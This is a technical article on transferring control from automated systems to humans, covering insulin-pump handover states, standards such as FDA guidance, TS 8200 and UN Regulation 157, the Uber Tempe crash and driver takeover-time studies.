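# Handing control from an AI system back to a human: transfer, safe and hot-standby states

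## The stages of a handover and the terms used for them

A handover from an AI system to a human transfers authority over a process from software that has been acting by itself to a person who must take over. The process may be steering a car, delivering a drug into a vein, operating the valves of a chemical plant or completing a half-finished task on a computer. The problems of sharing work between people and machines predate AI. When industry began to automate on a large scale, human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, wrote about "ironies of automation" and "automation surprises". The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* traces such problems to the mistaken assumption that automation replaces people, when in practice it changes what they do. Someone who used to run the process now watches a machine run it, and may have to take over at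 short notice while something is going wrong.

York's example is an insulin pump in an intensive care unit. The pump sets its own rate from readings of the patient's blood sugar, but the insulin stops having enough effect. The software predicts that it will not be able to bring the blood sugar under control, so it posts an alert in the electronic health record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can look up the reason for the alert, the insulin given so far and the pump's projection. The pump's designer has to decide when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over and how. Those decisions still leave open whether the pump keeps changing the rate while the nurse walks to the bed, whether the software keeps calculating once the nurse has control, and what conditions must be met before the software regains control.

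The University of York's *Handling change during operation* covers these details. Both pages come from SAM (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems), a demonstrator project of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York. A charity funded the programme, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*. The Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*, an entry in the UK's register of health research, lists Mark Sujan as the contact and Human Reliability Associates as the sponsor. The researchers planned to interview patients, clinical staff, hospital managers, manufacturers and regulators, and then to try existing safety analysis methods on a prototype that ran on simulated data, outside clinical practice. The University of York's project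 summary, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, lists four use scenarios at different levels of automation and three methods of analysis.

The guidance is therefore the judgement of people who studied infusion work closely but had little experience with autonomous pumps to draw on. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, still treated the subject as theoretical. They put the share of US hospitals that connect their pumps to electronic records at 9% to 15%. The alert in York's example needs that connection.

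### York's five definitions

The SAM team wants each hospital to write a handover procedure around five definitions.

The safe limits define how far the AI's authority extends before a clinician has to step in. The AI may cross a soft limit, which signals that a handover is near, but it must never cross a hard limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives examples of both, though not under those names, in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), its guidance for makers of devices that adjust treatment from the patient's own readings. Under this guidance, an automated anaesthesia device should never deliver a gas mixture with less than 21% oxygen, which is a hard limit. A device that has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target should tell the user, which works as a soft limit. York also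 asks whether the AI has the same authority as a clinician or less.

The transfer state is the AI's behaviour while the handover is still undecided. It might keep adjusting its output, hold it steady or return to the last output known to be good. The procedure must also set how long this may last. The safe state is the AI's behaviour once it has given up authority. York offers two options for this state. The AI can switch off and take no further part in the patient's care, or it can stay in "hot standby" so that authority can pass back to it later under the re-engagement criteria.

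York is more tentative about the fifth item, an audit log, which "may be needed". The log would record the clinical variables, environmental conditions and system parameters that shaped the AI's behaviour, in a form the clinician can absorb quickly. FDA separates the information a device gives the user as an automated mode ends, which it calls "exit criteria", from the data log, which is for people who later investigate a failure. This separation seems right, since a record complete enough for an investigator is far too long for a nurse to read while an alarm is sounding.

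FDA's guidance covers most of York's list. It covers the limits through constraints on delivery, and uses "entrance criteria" for the information the device must have before an automated mode begins. Its glossary has no term for York's safe state. The guidance is nonbinding, and FDA did not intend it to give specific recommendations on machine learning.

### The sequence as a state machine

York's definitions can be arranged as a finite state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A handover needs five states.

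At the start, the AI has control. A handover request moves the system into transfer, where the AI still determines the output, restricted in whatever way the designer chose, and the human has a limited time to accept. If the human accepts in time, the system enters human control, with the AI off or in standby. If the time runs out first, the system enters fallback and does whatever the designer judged least dangerous without human help (for a car, perhaps stopping). The human can still take over from fallback. During re-engagement, the stage that returns control to the AI, the human keeps control while the checks run, and the AI regains it only if they succeed.

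In an example with invented figures, the pump has been running at its maximum rate for 30 minutes at 14:00, and the blood sugar is still climbing. That crosses a soft limit, so the software alerts the nurse, freezes the rate and starts a five-minute clock. The nurse accepts control at 14:03. Fallback would have begun at 14:05 if the nurse had not accepted. At 16:00 the nurse asks the software to resume, and it prompts for the amount of insulin the nurse has given by hand since 14:03. FDA recommends this step so that the device stays within its safety constraints. If the nurse leaves the field blank, the system returns to human control.

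The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) allows three kinds of cause for these moves: a command from outside, an automatic change once defined conditions hold, and an external event that forces the change. The University of York guidance does not specify whether the AI monitors itself, another part of the care system monitors it independently, or both. The table shows one workable way to assign who may start each move in a system with both kinds of monitoring.

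| Move | The AI | The human | An independent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in control to transfer | Yes, on forecasting that it will pass a limit | Yes, at any time | Yes, on finding a fault that the AI missed |
| Transfer to human in control | No | Yes, by accepting | No |
| Transfer to fallback | Yes, when time runs out | No | Yes, above all if the AI has failed |
| Fallback to human in control | No | Yes | No |
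| Human in control to re-engagement | It may only offer | Yes | No |
| Re-engagement to AI in control | Only after its checks succeed | Yes, by confirming | It may only block |

The second row matters most because software that gives up control cannot make anyone take it. Every design therefore needs to specify what happens if nobody does.

The first row gives the reason for a separate monitor. In another of the University of York examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, but the pump fails to detect this, although it has managed septic patients successfully before. A pump that monitors only itself will not raise an alert in that case, because the alert depends on the same faulty assessment. The York example relies on the clinician to spot the discrepancy, helped by training and by the pump's explanation of its decisions. An independent monitor could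 also catch it, provided that it does not rely on the same assumptions about the patient.

TS 8200 also separates sufficient conditions, which cause a transition by themselves, from necessary ones, which must hold for the transition to happen but do not cause it. In a handover, a single fault should be sufficient to take control away from the AI. A working sensor, an up-to-date dose record and the nurse's consent are each necessary to return control to the AI, but none should be sufficient alone.

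"Fallback" means different things in different documents. The FDA uses "fallback mode" for the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its normal operation. In its example, a sensor comes loose, and the device keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate while it notifies the user. In the state machine above, this is still transfer, because the user has been notified and may still respond. Fallback begins only when the time to respond runs out.

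### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

York describes the stages of a handover, and TS 8200 defines terms for what is transferred. A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that applies a control. Engagement of control is the process in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and it can include a confirmation. Disengagement of control is the process in which a controller releases a set of control points. Transfer of control is the change from one controller to another, and it consists of both engagement and disengagement.

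These terms need adjusting to fit the pump, because in TS 8200 the AI is the system under control and its controller is always outside it. In the intensive care unit, the AI also controls the infusion, while the nurse supervises the AI. A handover gives the nurse control of the pump's rate setting. The nurse already controlled the switch that turns the AI's automatic mode on and off.

Under these definitions, engagement and disengagement are separate acts, so their order matters. The pump has no controller for a while if the AI disengages before the nurse engages, and briefly has two if the nurse engages first. ISO/IEC also note that a transfer does not require the new controller to do anything with the controls, so a nurse who has accepted the pump has control of it even before touching the rate. Takeover time, which runs from the system's request to the human's first deliberate input, can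 therefore end later than the transfer.

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones. A pump is therefore in an unsafe state whenever nobody can tell whether the nurse or the AI is setting the rate, even if the rate is right. The worst case for a handover is the out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. Pressing "manual" on a frozen pump does nothing, so the nurse needs a way to stop the flow that does not depend on the failed software.

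ISO and IEC distinguish safety from correct operation. Their example is an AI that assesses loan applications and blocks one because it wrongly predicted that the applicant would not repay. The system has not performed as specified, but in their view it has not entered an unsafe state. The example is debatable because the refused applicant would surely call the result an unwanted consequence. Whether the system stayed safe therefore depends on whose wishes count in applying the definition.

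The reverse case, a system that works as specified but is unsafe, is more troubling for handovers. FDA describes how a device can hide a patient's deterioration. It might, for example, keep blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug. Because the pressure stays normal, the bedside monitor sounds no alarm, and staff miss a decline they would have noticed without the device. A handover rule triggered only by faults would not work here, because nothing has failed. The trigger has to include how much the AI is intervening, such as the dose it needs to hold the target, as well as the result.

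### Two meanings of "safe state"

In the University of York's guidance, "safe state" describes the AI after it has given up authority. Safety engineers usually use the phrase for a condition of the patient, vehicle or plant in which harm is acceptably unlikely. York also uses it in this second sense in a more general entry, *Defining safe system response to changes*, which describes returning the whole system to a safe state once someone has detected a dangerous change.

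An AI system can be in its safe state while the process it was controlling is in a dangerous condition. For example, the AI may switch itself off as specified when a nurse takes over, even though the patient's blood sugar is falling fast. It is clearer to use "safe state" only for the AI and "safe condition" for the process. If a specification requires only that "the system shall enter a safe state", the reader has to guess which is meant, and a supplier could meet the requirement by turning the software off.

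Handing over control does not by itself produce a safe condition either. According to the same York entry, returning control to an operator may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others. The entry's space for practical guidance reads "To be determined". York developed its five definitions for healthcare, so applying them to cars or software agents extends them beyond their original use.

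### Hot, warm and cold standby

The phrase "hot standby" comes from redundancy engineering, which keeps spare units ready in case a working one fails. *Allocations of Cold Standbys to Series and Parallel Systems with Dependent Components* (2018) describes the three usual types of spare. A hot spare runs in parallel with the original from the start. A cold spare starts working only after the original fails. A warm spare is between the two, and it fails at a lower rate while waiting than it would in full use.

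Definitions differ on whether an item in hot standby is operating. *Standby Redundancy*, from the reliability software company PTC, describes a hot spare as powered and ready to activate but not operating. Electropedia's *hot standby state* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, leaves the question open. It defines the term as a "standby state providing for immediate operation upon demand" and notes that some applications count such an item as operating. Both definitions require the item to be ready to operate.

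*Statistical analysis of redundant systems with "warm" stand-by units* (2007) points out that a hot spare works under the same stress as the main unit, so it is equally likely to fail first. A cold spare avoids that wear, but its failure rate may rise during and after the switch because it has not warmed up. In software, the main drawback of a cold start is the delay. *Cold, warm, and hot standby*, part of the documentation for the QNX operating system, describes the steps as noticing the failure, loading the program from storage, initialising it and bringing it into service.

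In hot standby, the insulin pump's software keeps reading the blood sugar and calculating a pump rate, but does not send it to the motor. In warm standby, the program might stay loaded and keep its records current without calculating doses. An AI that has been off has to start cold, and it will have no record of what the nurse gave in the meantime unless someone enters it.

Unlike a spare part, which replaces a broken unit, an AI in standby is the unit that gave up control, possibly because its sensor or its model of the patient was wrong. Hot standby keeps the AI ready to resume at once but does not correct any such error.

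## What the AI does while control is being transferred

Between the alert and the moment the nurse accepts control, the pump is still delivering insulin, and only the software is setting the rate. The University of York guidance lets the designer choose between letting the software continue, holding the output constant, and reverting to the last good output. It does not recommend one option over the others, and could hardly do so for healthcare as a whole, because each is dangerous for some combination of process and fault. The designer has to consider how the process behaves when nobody adjusts it, and whether the fault that caused the handover has already distorted the output.

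### Continue, hold or revert

The AI can reasonably keep control during the transfer when its information is still good. A car nearing the end of its mapped route can drive normally until the driver takes the wheel, because its sensors work as well as they did a minute earlier. The designer must be able to trust the sensing, the situation must be one the algorithm was built for, and the actuator (the pump, valve or brake that carries out the command) must have room to adjust. An insulin pump already at its maximum rate meets the last condition in one direction only. The AI can still lower the rate if blood sugar starts to fall, which it could not do if the rate were frozen.

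Even when the AI is working well, letting it continue during a handover can cause problems. York notes that the outcome may change while the handover is undecided. For example, a nurse might read a rate of 4 units an hour on the screen, choose a plan, and then accept control of a pump that has since moved to 5.

The AI usually cannot stay in control during a handover if its sensor readings are in doubt. The FDA guidance lists many sources of measurement error, including noise from patient movement, calibration drift, and interference from other treatments. It also notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can be less accurate when oxygen is low. A ventilator that adjusts oxygen from such readings may therefore have its least accurate data when a handover is most likely. A backup sensor can allow the AI to continue, provided that the same disturbance does not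 affect both sensors.

Holding freezes the output, but the patient's condition can still change. A hold works for a process that settles by itself. If a radiator valve stays at one position, the room warms or cools until the heat coming in equals the heat going out. A tank that fills faster than it drains doesn't settle, so a hold is safe only until the tank is full. Blood sugar under a fixed insulin rate may level off eventually, but possibly at a dangerous value, so during a handover it is safer to assume that the rate can be held only for a limited time.

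Little should disturb the process during the hold, because a frozen output cannot respond to a meal, a change of position or a new drug, all of which the FDA lists as disturbances. The designer must also account for any drug that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. For example, insulin given ten minutes before the hold continues to lower blood sugar during it.

Holding the last output is a poor choice if the fault has already changed it. If a glucose sensor has drifted upwards for an hour and the software has raised the insulin rate to match, holding that rate continues the overdose.

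Reverting deals with that case because it goes back to an output from before the fault. This requires a record of earlier outputs and a reasonable estimate of when the fault began, and the patient's needs must not have changed since the earlier output. Drift has no clear start, which makes the estimate difficult. The patient's needs may be harder still to judge. If a clinician last checked the rate at noon, while a tube feed was running, and the feed stopped at one o'clock, the noon rate could be an overdose at two. York's phrase is "previous known good (safe) output", but the rate that was good at noon in this example may no longer be safe.

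In FDA's example, a pump switches to a preset rate when its sensor disconnects. This differs from reverting because the rate is chosen beforehand rather than taken from the pump's recent history, so no one has to work out when the fault began. But the preset rate may suit the average patient better than the one being treated. FDA warns that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, environments and clinical workflows, which is a reason to have a clinician set the default for each patient when the automatic mode starts.

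None of the static options works for a fast process that needs constant correction. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second, and if it holds its steering angle while a bend tightens, it will soon leave its lane. The AI has to keep steering with whatever sensing it has left until the driver responds, or bring the car to a stop.

### Continuing with less authority

A designer can also let the AI continue within narrower limits. For normal operation, FDA suggests upper and lower limits on delivery, a limit on the total over time, and a limit on how fast the output may change. These could be tightened during a transfer. The insulin software might still be allowed to lower the rate but not to raise it. This restriction makes sense when the sensor may be reading too high, because its likely drawback is high blood sugar, which usually does harm more slowly than low blood sugar.

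The limits on the AI have to restrict dangerous actions and leave protective ones free. For insulin, the protective action seems easy to identify, because giving less is usually safer for half an hour. It is harder to identify for a car, because braking protects the people in front but endangers the people behind.

When software is already suspect, something else should also enforce its limits. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, describes limiting the controlled output, sometimes mechanically, and using components outside the control loop to check whether the output is plausible. For example, a mechanical limit on a pump's motor still holds if the software computes a rate that is too high.

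If a device controls more than one thing, its fallback behaviour has to be chosen for all of them together. FDA describes a device that manages blood pressure with one drug and the depth of anaesthesia with another. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure. If the anaesthetic loop fails and its rate is held too high, the blood pressure loop, which is still running, will give more of its own drug to compensate, and this hides the excess anaesthetic. An assessor who examined either loop alone might find its behaviour acceptable.

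The AI can also use these options in sequence. A brief gap in the signal may be only a movement artefact, so a pump could hold its rate for a minute or two, then switch to the preset rate if the signal does not return. The wait needs its own limit, based on how long the process can safely continue this way, even if the software's checks take longer.

### How long a hold can last: a worked example

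The figures in this example are illustrative and not clinical guidance. A patient's glucose is 6.4 mmol/L and falling by 0.08 mmol/L a minute while the pump holds the insulin rate steady. The lower limit is 4.0 mmol/L. A reduced insulin rate needs 15 minutes to take effect.

The time until glucose reaches the limit is the distance to the limit divided by the rate of fall:

(6.4 − 4.0) / 0.08 = 30 minutes

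The longest permissible hold is that time minus the time the corrective action needs:

30 − 15 = 15 minutes

Those 15 minutes have to cover the alarm, the walk to the bed, the nurse's decision and the change of rate, as well as equipment delays such as sensor lag or a slow pump start. The calculation gives the most time people can have, and how long they really need is a separate question.

At the end of the permitted hold, glucose is still 5.2 mmol/L. A minute later it is about 5.1, and a reduced rate can no longer act before glucose reaches 4.0, although a nurse who arrives then may reasonably think there is time to spare. The soft limit for this patient should therefore be no lower than 5.2. The limit depends on how fast glucose is falling, and at 0.12 mmol/L a minute the same calculation would put it at 5.8.

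Small errors in the inputs use up the time quickly.

| Assumption | Minutes until 4.0 mmol/L | Longest hold in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as given | 30 | 15 |
| The reduced rate needs 20 minutes to act | 30 | 10 |
| Glucose is falling by 0.10 a minute | 24 | 9 |
| The sensor reads 0.5 too high | About 24 | About 9 |
| The sensor reads 0.5 too high and the fall is 0.10 a minute | 19 | 4 |

A design that allows the full 15 minutes has no margin for error. Two modest errors shorten the safe period to 4 minutes, which may be less than a busy nurse needs to reach the bed.

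If the same patient's pump reverted to an earlier, higher rate that made glucose fall by 0.12 a minute, glucose would reach the limit in 20 minutes and the nurse would have 5 minutes to act. If the AI could still lower the rate, it could do so at once, and the reduction would take effect at minute 15, when glucose would be about 5.2. Letting the AI reduce the rate is clearly better here than holding the rate constant, provided that the sensor is working correctly.

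If the sensor is the reason for the handover, the pump cannot rely on the 6.4 or the 0.08 to work out how long it may safely hold. The time limit then has to come from figures fixed in advance, such as the fastest plausible fall for this kind of patient and the largest sensor error that could go undetected.

### Fallback modes in insulin systems and other medical devices

FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices covers automatic insulin delivery, and its recommendations outline how such a system should leave automatic mode. The trigger may be a fault in the sensor or pump, a loss of communication between components, or a disturbance in the patient that the algorithm cannot manage. The pump then switches to its preset rate, which is meant to be temporary because a person should respond. FDA sets no time limit for that response and leaves the manufacturer to work out how long a user can take before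 a hazardous situation develops.

The guidance also doesn't say how often insulin users' pumps drop out of automatic mode, which matters for the design. A rough preset rate is adequate if the pump uses it twice a year, but a rate used most nights is a regular part of the treatment and should be tested as thoroughly as the algorithm. Manufacturers could get these figures from their own records, since FDA recommends that devices log every change of mode, including each entry into a fallback mode. It also recommends that clinical studies collect data on how users respond when this happens.

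For details of fallback modes, FDA refers manufacturers to an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2007). Part 1-10 of the standard covers closed-loop control of a patient's condition and defines a fallback mode in almost the same words as FDA. It explicitly covers controllers that use neural networks, as well as adaptive and fuzzy controllers, so it is more directly relevant to AI than FDA's guidance.

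The definition of a fallback mode covers less than York's transfer state, because it applies only after a fault has stopped the controller. It excludes an AI that keeps adjusting the dose while it waits for a nurse, and one that is working properly but hands over because a patient has crossed a soft limit. A manufacturer could carefully specify every fallback mode and still leave those two cases undefined. FDA's recommendations go a little further and also cover disturbances in the patient and mode changes caused by the patient's condition.

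The final draft of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), an amendment to the same standard, also requires that equipment be able to log the target, the controller's output, the measured value of the variable it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. For an insulin pump, the first three would be the target blood sugar, the insulin rate and the measured blood sugar. The device's hazards determine how detailed the log must be and how long it must run. A pump that reverts to an earlier rate could take it from such a log, but the log doesn't record whether that rate was good. Someone has to judge that, perhaps a clinician who confirms a rate at each check.

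According to the Johner Institute, the standard requires a conforming alarm wherever a fallback is necessary. It also calls for manufacturers to specify how the device behaves in the worst case as well as in normal operation. The institute quotes the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce the risks from a single fault in a device with software. A second edition of part 1-10 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* is due, and a working group has prepared a draft.

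FDA's most useful recommendation for the transfer state is that a fallback mode should not impede the user's ability to take over safely. A device that falls back to a preset rate behind a locked screen does not meet this recommendation if the nurse lacks the code needed to change the rate. FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the device's programming, and to verify that users can perform the task the fallback relies on.

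### The Uber crash in Tempe

An automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a transfer state that depended on such an assumption. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software and the operator did.

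Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took control. It did not alert her when this second began.

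| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and predicted no conflict with the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Placed an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
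| 1.2 | 43.2 | Found a bicycle fully in its path, with no room left to steer around it, and began action suppression | Still looking down |
| About 1 | No separate reading | Continued action suppression | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended action suppression, sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged when she took control | Began to steer left |

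In York's terms, action suppression was close to a hold. For one second, the car kept to its existing plan, which included slowing slightly for a turn ahead. The calculation from the glucose example shows that no hold was safe. The car had 1.2 seconds before it reached the pedestrian when the hold began, and Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up meant it needed 1.4 seconds just to reach the maximum braking the software allowed.

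Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The worry was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not attribute those to false braking. But the worry explains why Uber delayed the braking much better than it explains why the car gave no alert at the start of the second, since an alert would not have made the car brake or swerve.

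Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She had to recognise the hazard herself, because the system did not warn her that it had detected one and was withholding braking. The alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact. She steered just before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

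An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably also have come too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after the system signalled that it was disengaging. Although this is only one observation, it suggests that a useful warning had to come well before the software recognised an emergency. The software had been changing its classification of the pedestrian for several seconds, and it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history at each change, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The repeated changes were a sign that its sensing was unreliable. A monitor that counted them could have slowed the car or alerted the operator earlier, though Uber would have had to find out how many false alerts such a rule produced.

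When the one-second action suppression ended, the software could brake as hard as its limits permitted only if that would prevent the collision. Because a collision was now unavoidable within those limits, the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown, and wrongly ruled out hard braking to make the impact less severe. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment action suppression began would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph. This is only a rough estimate of what the design gave up, because it assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, which real brakes do not do and Uber's limit did not allow.

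The car had another safeguard, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Uber and Volvo had given two reasons for not running both systems at once. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber avoided this conflict of authority by disabling Volvo's system.

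The same Uber car handled planned handovers much better, even though the operator needed less warning for them. It alerted her before it left its mapped area. If she did not respond, it sounded a second alert as it disengaged and began to slow down.

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her, rather than the transfer design, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely as trust in it grows. These findings are compatible with a failure of the transfer state, because Uber's design was safe only if the operator was already watching, and NTSB regards prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising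 automation. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while Uber's own system drove, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision.

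## How long the transfer may last

When Uber's one-second hold began, the car was already too close to the pedestrian to stop. A designer can look for this kind of error in advance with an inequality:

time to the hazard > time allowed to the human + time the fallback needs

The limit on the pump's hold in the glucose example came from the same rule.

### A closed lane on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) and its lane closes 450 m ahead. If the driver does not respond, the car will brake at 3 m/s² until it stops. The distance it needs is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

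30² / (2 × 3) = 150 m

Braking must therefore start within the first 300 m. The car covers 300 m in 10 seconds, so the driver has 10 seconds at most.

The driver has 10 seconds before braking must begin. The closure is 15 seconds away at constant speed, and braking from 30 m/s uses 150 m, which the car would cover in 5 seconds at 30 m/s. Subtracting the 10 seconds that braking takes would leave only 5, which is too few because the car covers less ground as it slows. Working in metres and converting to seconds at the end avoids this mistake.

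Other assumptions change the answer a good deal.

| Assumption | Braking distance (m) | Longest time for the driver (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as given | 150 | 10 |
| The car brakes at 4 m/s² | 113 | 11.3 |
| A wet road limits braking to 2 m/s² | 225 | 7.5 |
| The car learns of the closure at 300 m | 150 | 5 |
| The car is travelling at 36 m/s (about 80 mph) | 216 | 6.5 |

The car can gain time by slowing down while it waits. Slowing at 1 m/s² to 20 m/s takes 10 seconds and 250 m. Stopping from 20 m/s then needs only 67 m, so the car can travel for another 6.7 seconds, or 133 m, before it has to brake. This gives the driver almost 17 seconds instead of 10, though the drivers behind have to cope with a slower car.

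A budget that just satisfies the inequality protects a driver who never responds better than one who responds late. At 9 seconds, the fallback can still stop the car comfortably. A driver who takes control at that moment is 180 m from the closure and must start braking within one second to stop in time at 3 m/s², which leaves little time to look around. If two seconds pass before the brakes take hold, the car must brake at 3.75 m/s².

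### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version capped their speed at 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h.

The system must keep driving during a transition demand. It may slow the car but may not stop it unless the situation requires that, for instance because something is blocking the road, with a small exception for warning jolts that begin below 20 km/h. A system that can change lanes should not begin a routine lane change if it knows that a demand will start partway through. Any on-board display that the driver was using for something other than driving switches off when the demand starts.

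The demand to take over begins with a visual signal, along with a sound, a vibration or both. Within 4 seconds it must escalate, and it stays escalated until it ends. If the car is moving, the escalated demand must include a warning the driver can feel. If the driver has not taken over, the fallback may not start until at least 10 seconds after the demand began. The cause of the demand determines when it has to begin.

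| Cause | Example | When the demand must begin | Earliest fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The car's motorway exit | Early enough for the fallback to stop the car before the event | After 10 seconds |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | On detection | After 10 seconds |
| Failure that stops the system meeting the rules | Loss of one sensor | Immediately on detection | After 10 seconds |
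| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Loss of power or brakes | Immediately on detection | At once |

Only the rule for planned events contains the whole inequality. During the fallback, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s that continues for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate covers about 413 m before it stops, so the demand has to begin at least that far before the exit. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs the full 450 m of the motorway example.

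For an unplanned event, the sensors often cannot give ten seconds' warning. The regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each speed, and interpolation gives about 106 m at 30 m/s. The car covers that distance in 3.5 seconds. It needs 90 m to stop at 5 m/s², the braking rate behind the regulation's figures, which leaves about half a second to react. The system must therefore deal with an obstacle at that distance by itself, whether or not a transition demand is active. Waiting ten seconds for the driver is reasonable only while the system can still brake for whatever appears ahead. This is why a severe failure has its own rule. The system may then be unable to meet the requirements, so the United Nations asks only that it aim to enable a safe transition.

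The regulation sets no maximum for the wait, which can be long when the driver is unresponsive. The system must judge the driver unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, which may last up to 15 seconds before a transition demand must begin. If a driver falls asleep just after showing both signs, a system that uses the full intervals will not start its fallback for at least 55 seconds. The system can act sooner, because the regulation lets it judge the driver unavailable at any time.

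These time limits apply to one class of system. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the UN's broader regulation on automated driving.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each time ran from the takeover request, or from the critical event if the car gave no request. The average of the means was 2.72 seconds, well under ten seconds, but individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

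Much of that range comes from the task the driver is doing and the type of warning. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average than those who were not, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers took about 1.4 seconds less when the request included a sound or a vibration than when it was only visual, though that comparison rests on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

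The mean takeover time is the wrong figure for setting the limit because many drivers need longer. Takeover times are also skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures how much the 520 means differ from one another, so it does not describe these slow drivers. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on that study, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual times could have been much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

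*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and tabulates means and standard deviations of takeover times from several of them. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task had 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h. They averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.32 in medium traffic. In a study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading when a low-urgency request came averaged 4.33 seconds. Drivers given a 60-second countdown by Politis and colleagues averaged 19.8 seconds.

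The table gives estimates for the slow end of each group, calculated from the group's mean and standard deviation. The calculation assumes that times follow a log-normal distribution, which is skewed. Zhang and colleagues found that this distribution fit their set of means better than a normal curve, but it may not fit individual drivers' times equally well.

| Group | Mean and standard deviation (s) | 95% respond within (s) | 99% respond within (s) | Slower than 10 s |
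|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, light traffic | 2.58 (0.97) | 4.4 | 5.6 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Young drivers, medium traffic | 3.32 (1.44) | 6.0 | 8.0 | About 1 in 500 |
| Older drivers reading, low urgency | 4.33 (1.84) | 7.8 | 10.3 | About 1 in 80 |
| Drivers with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 (9.3) | 37 | 51 | About 9 in 10 |

If the time limit were set at the mean time for young drivers in medium traffic, about four in ten of them would miss it. A ten-second limit covers nearly all of that group, but fewer of the older drivers who were reading. One late response in 80 is a lot for a system that hands over control every day.

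Even these estimates may be optimistic. An experiment with a few dozen people cannot measure how long the slowest driver in 500 takes, so the extreme figures depend heavily on the assumed curve. Researchers may also remove the worst cases. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study described below, excluded trials with no identifiable control input. That is sensible for studying how people steer and brake, but a designer setting a time limit needs to know how many drivers did nothing.

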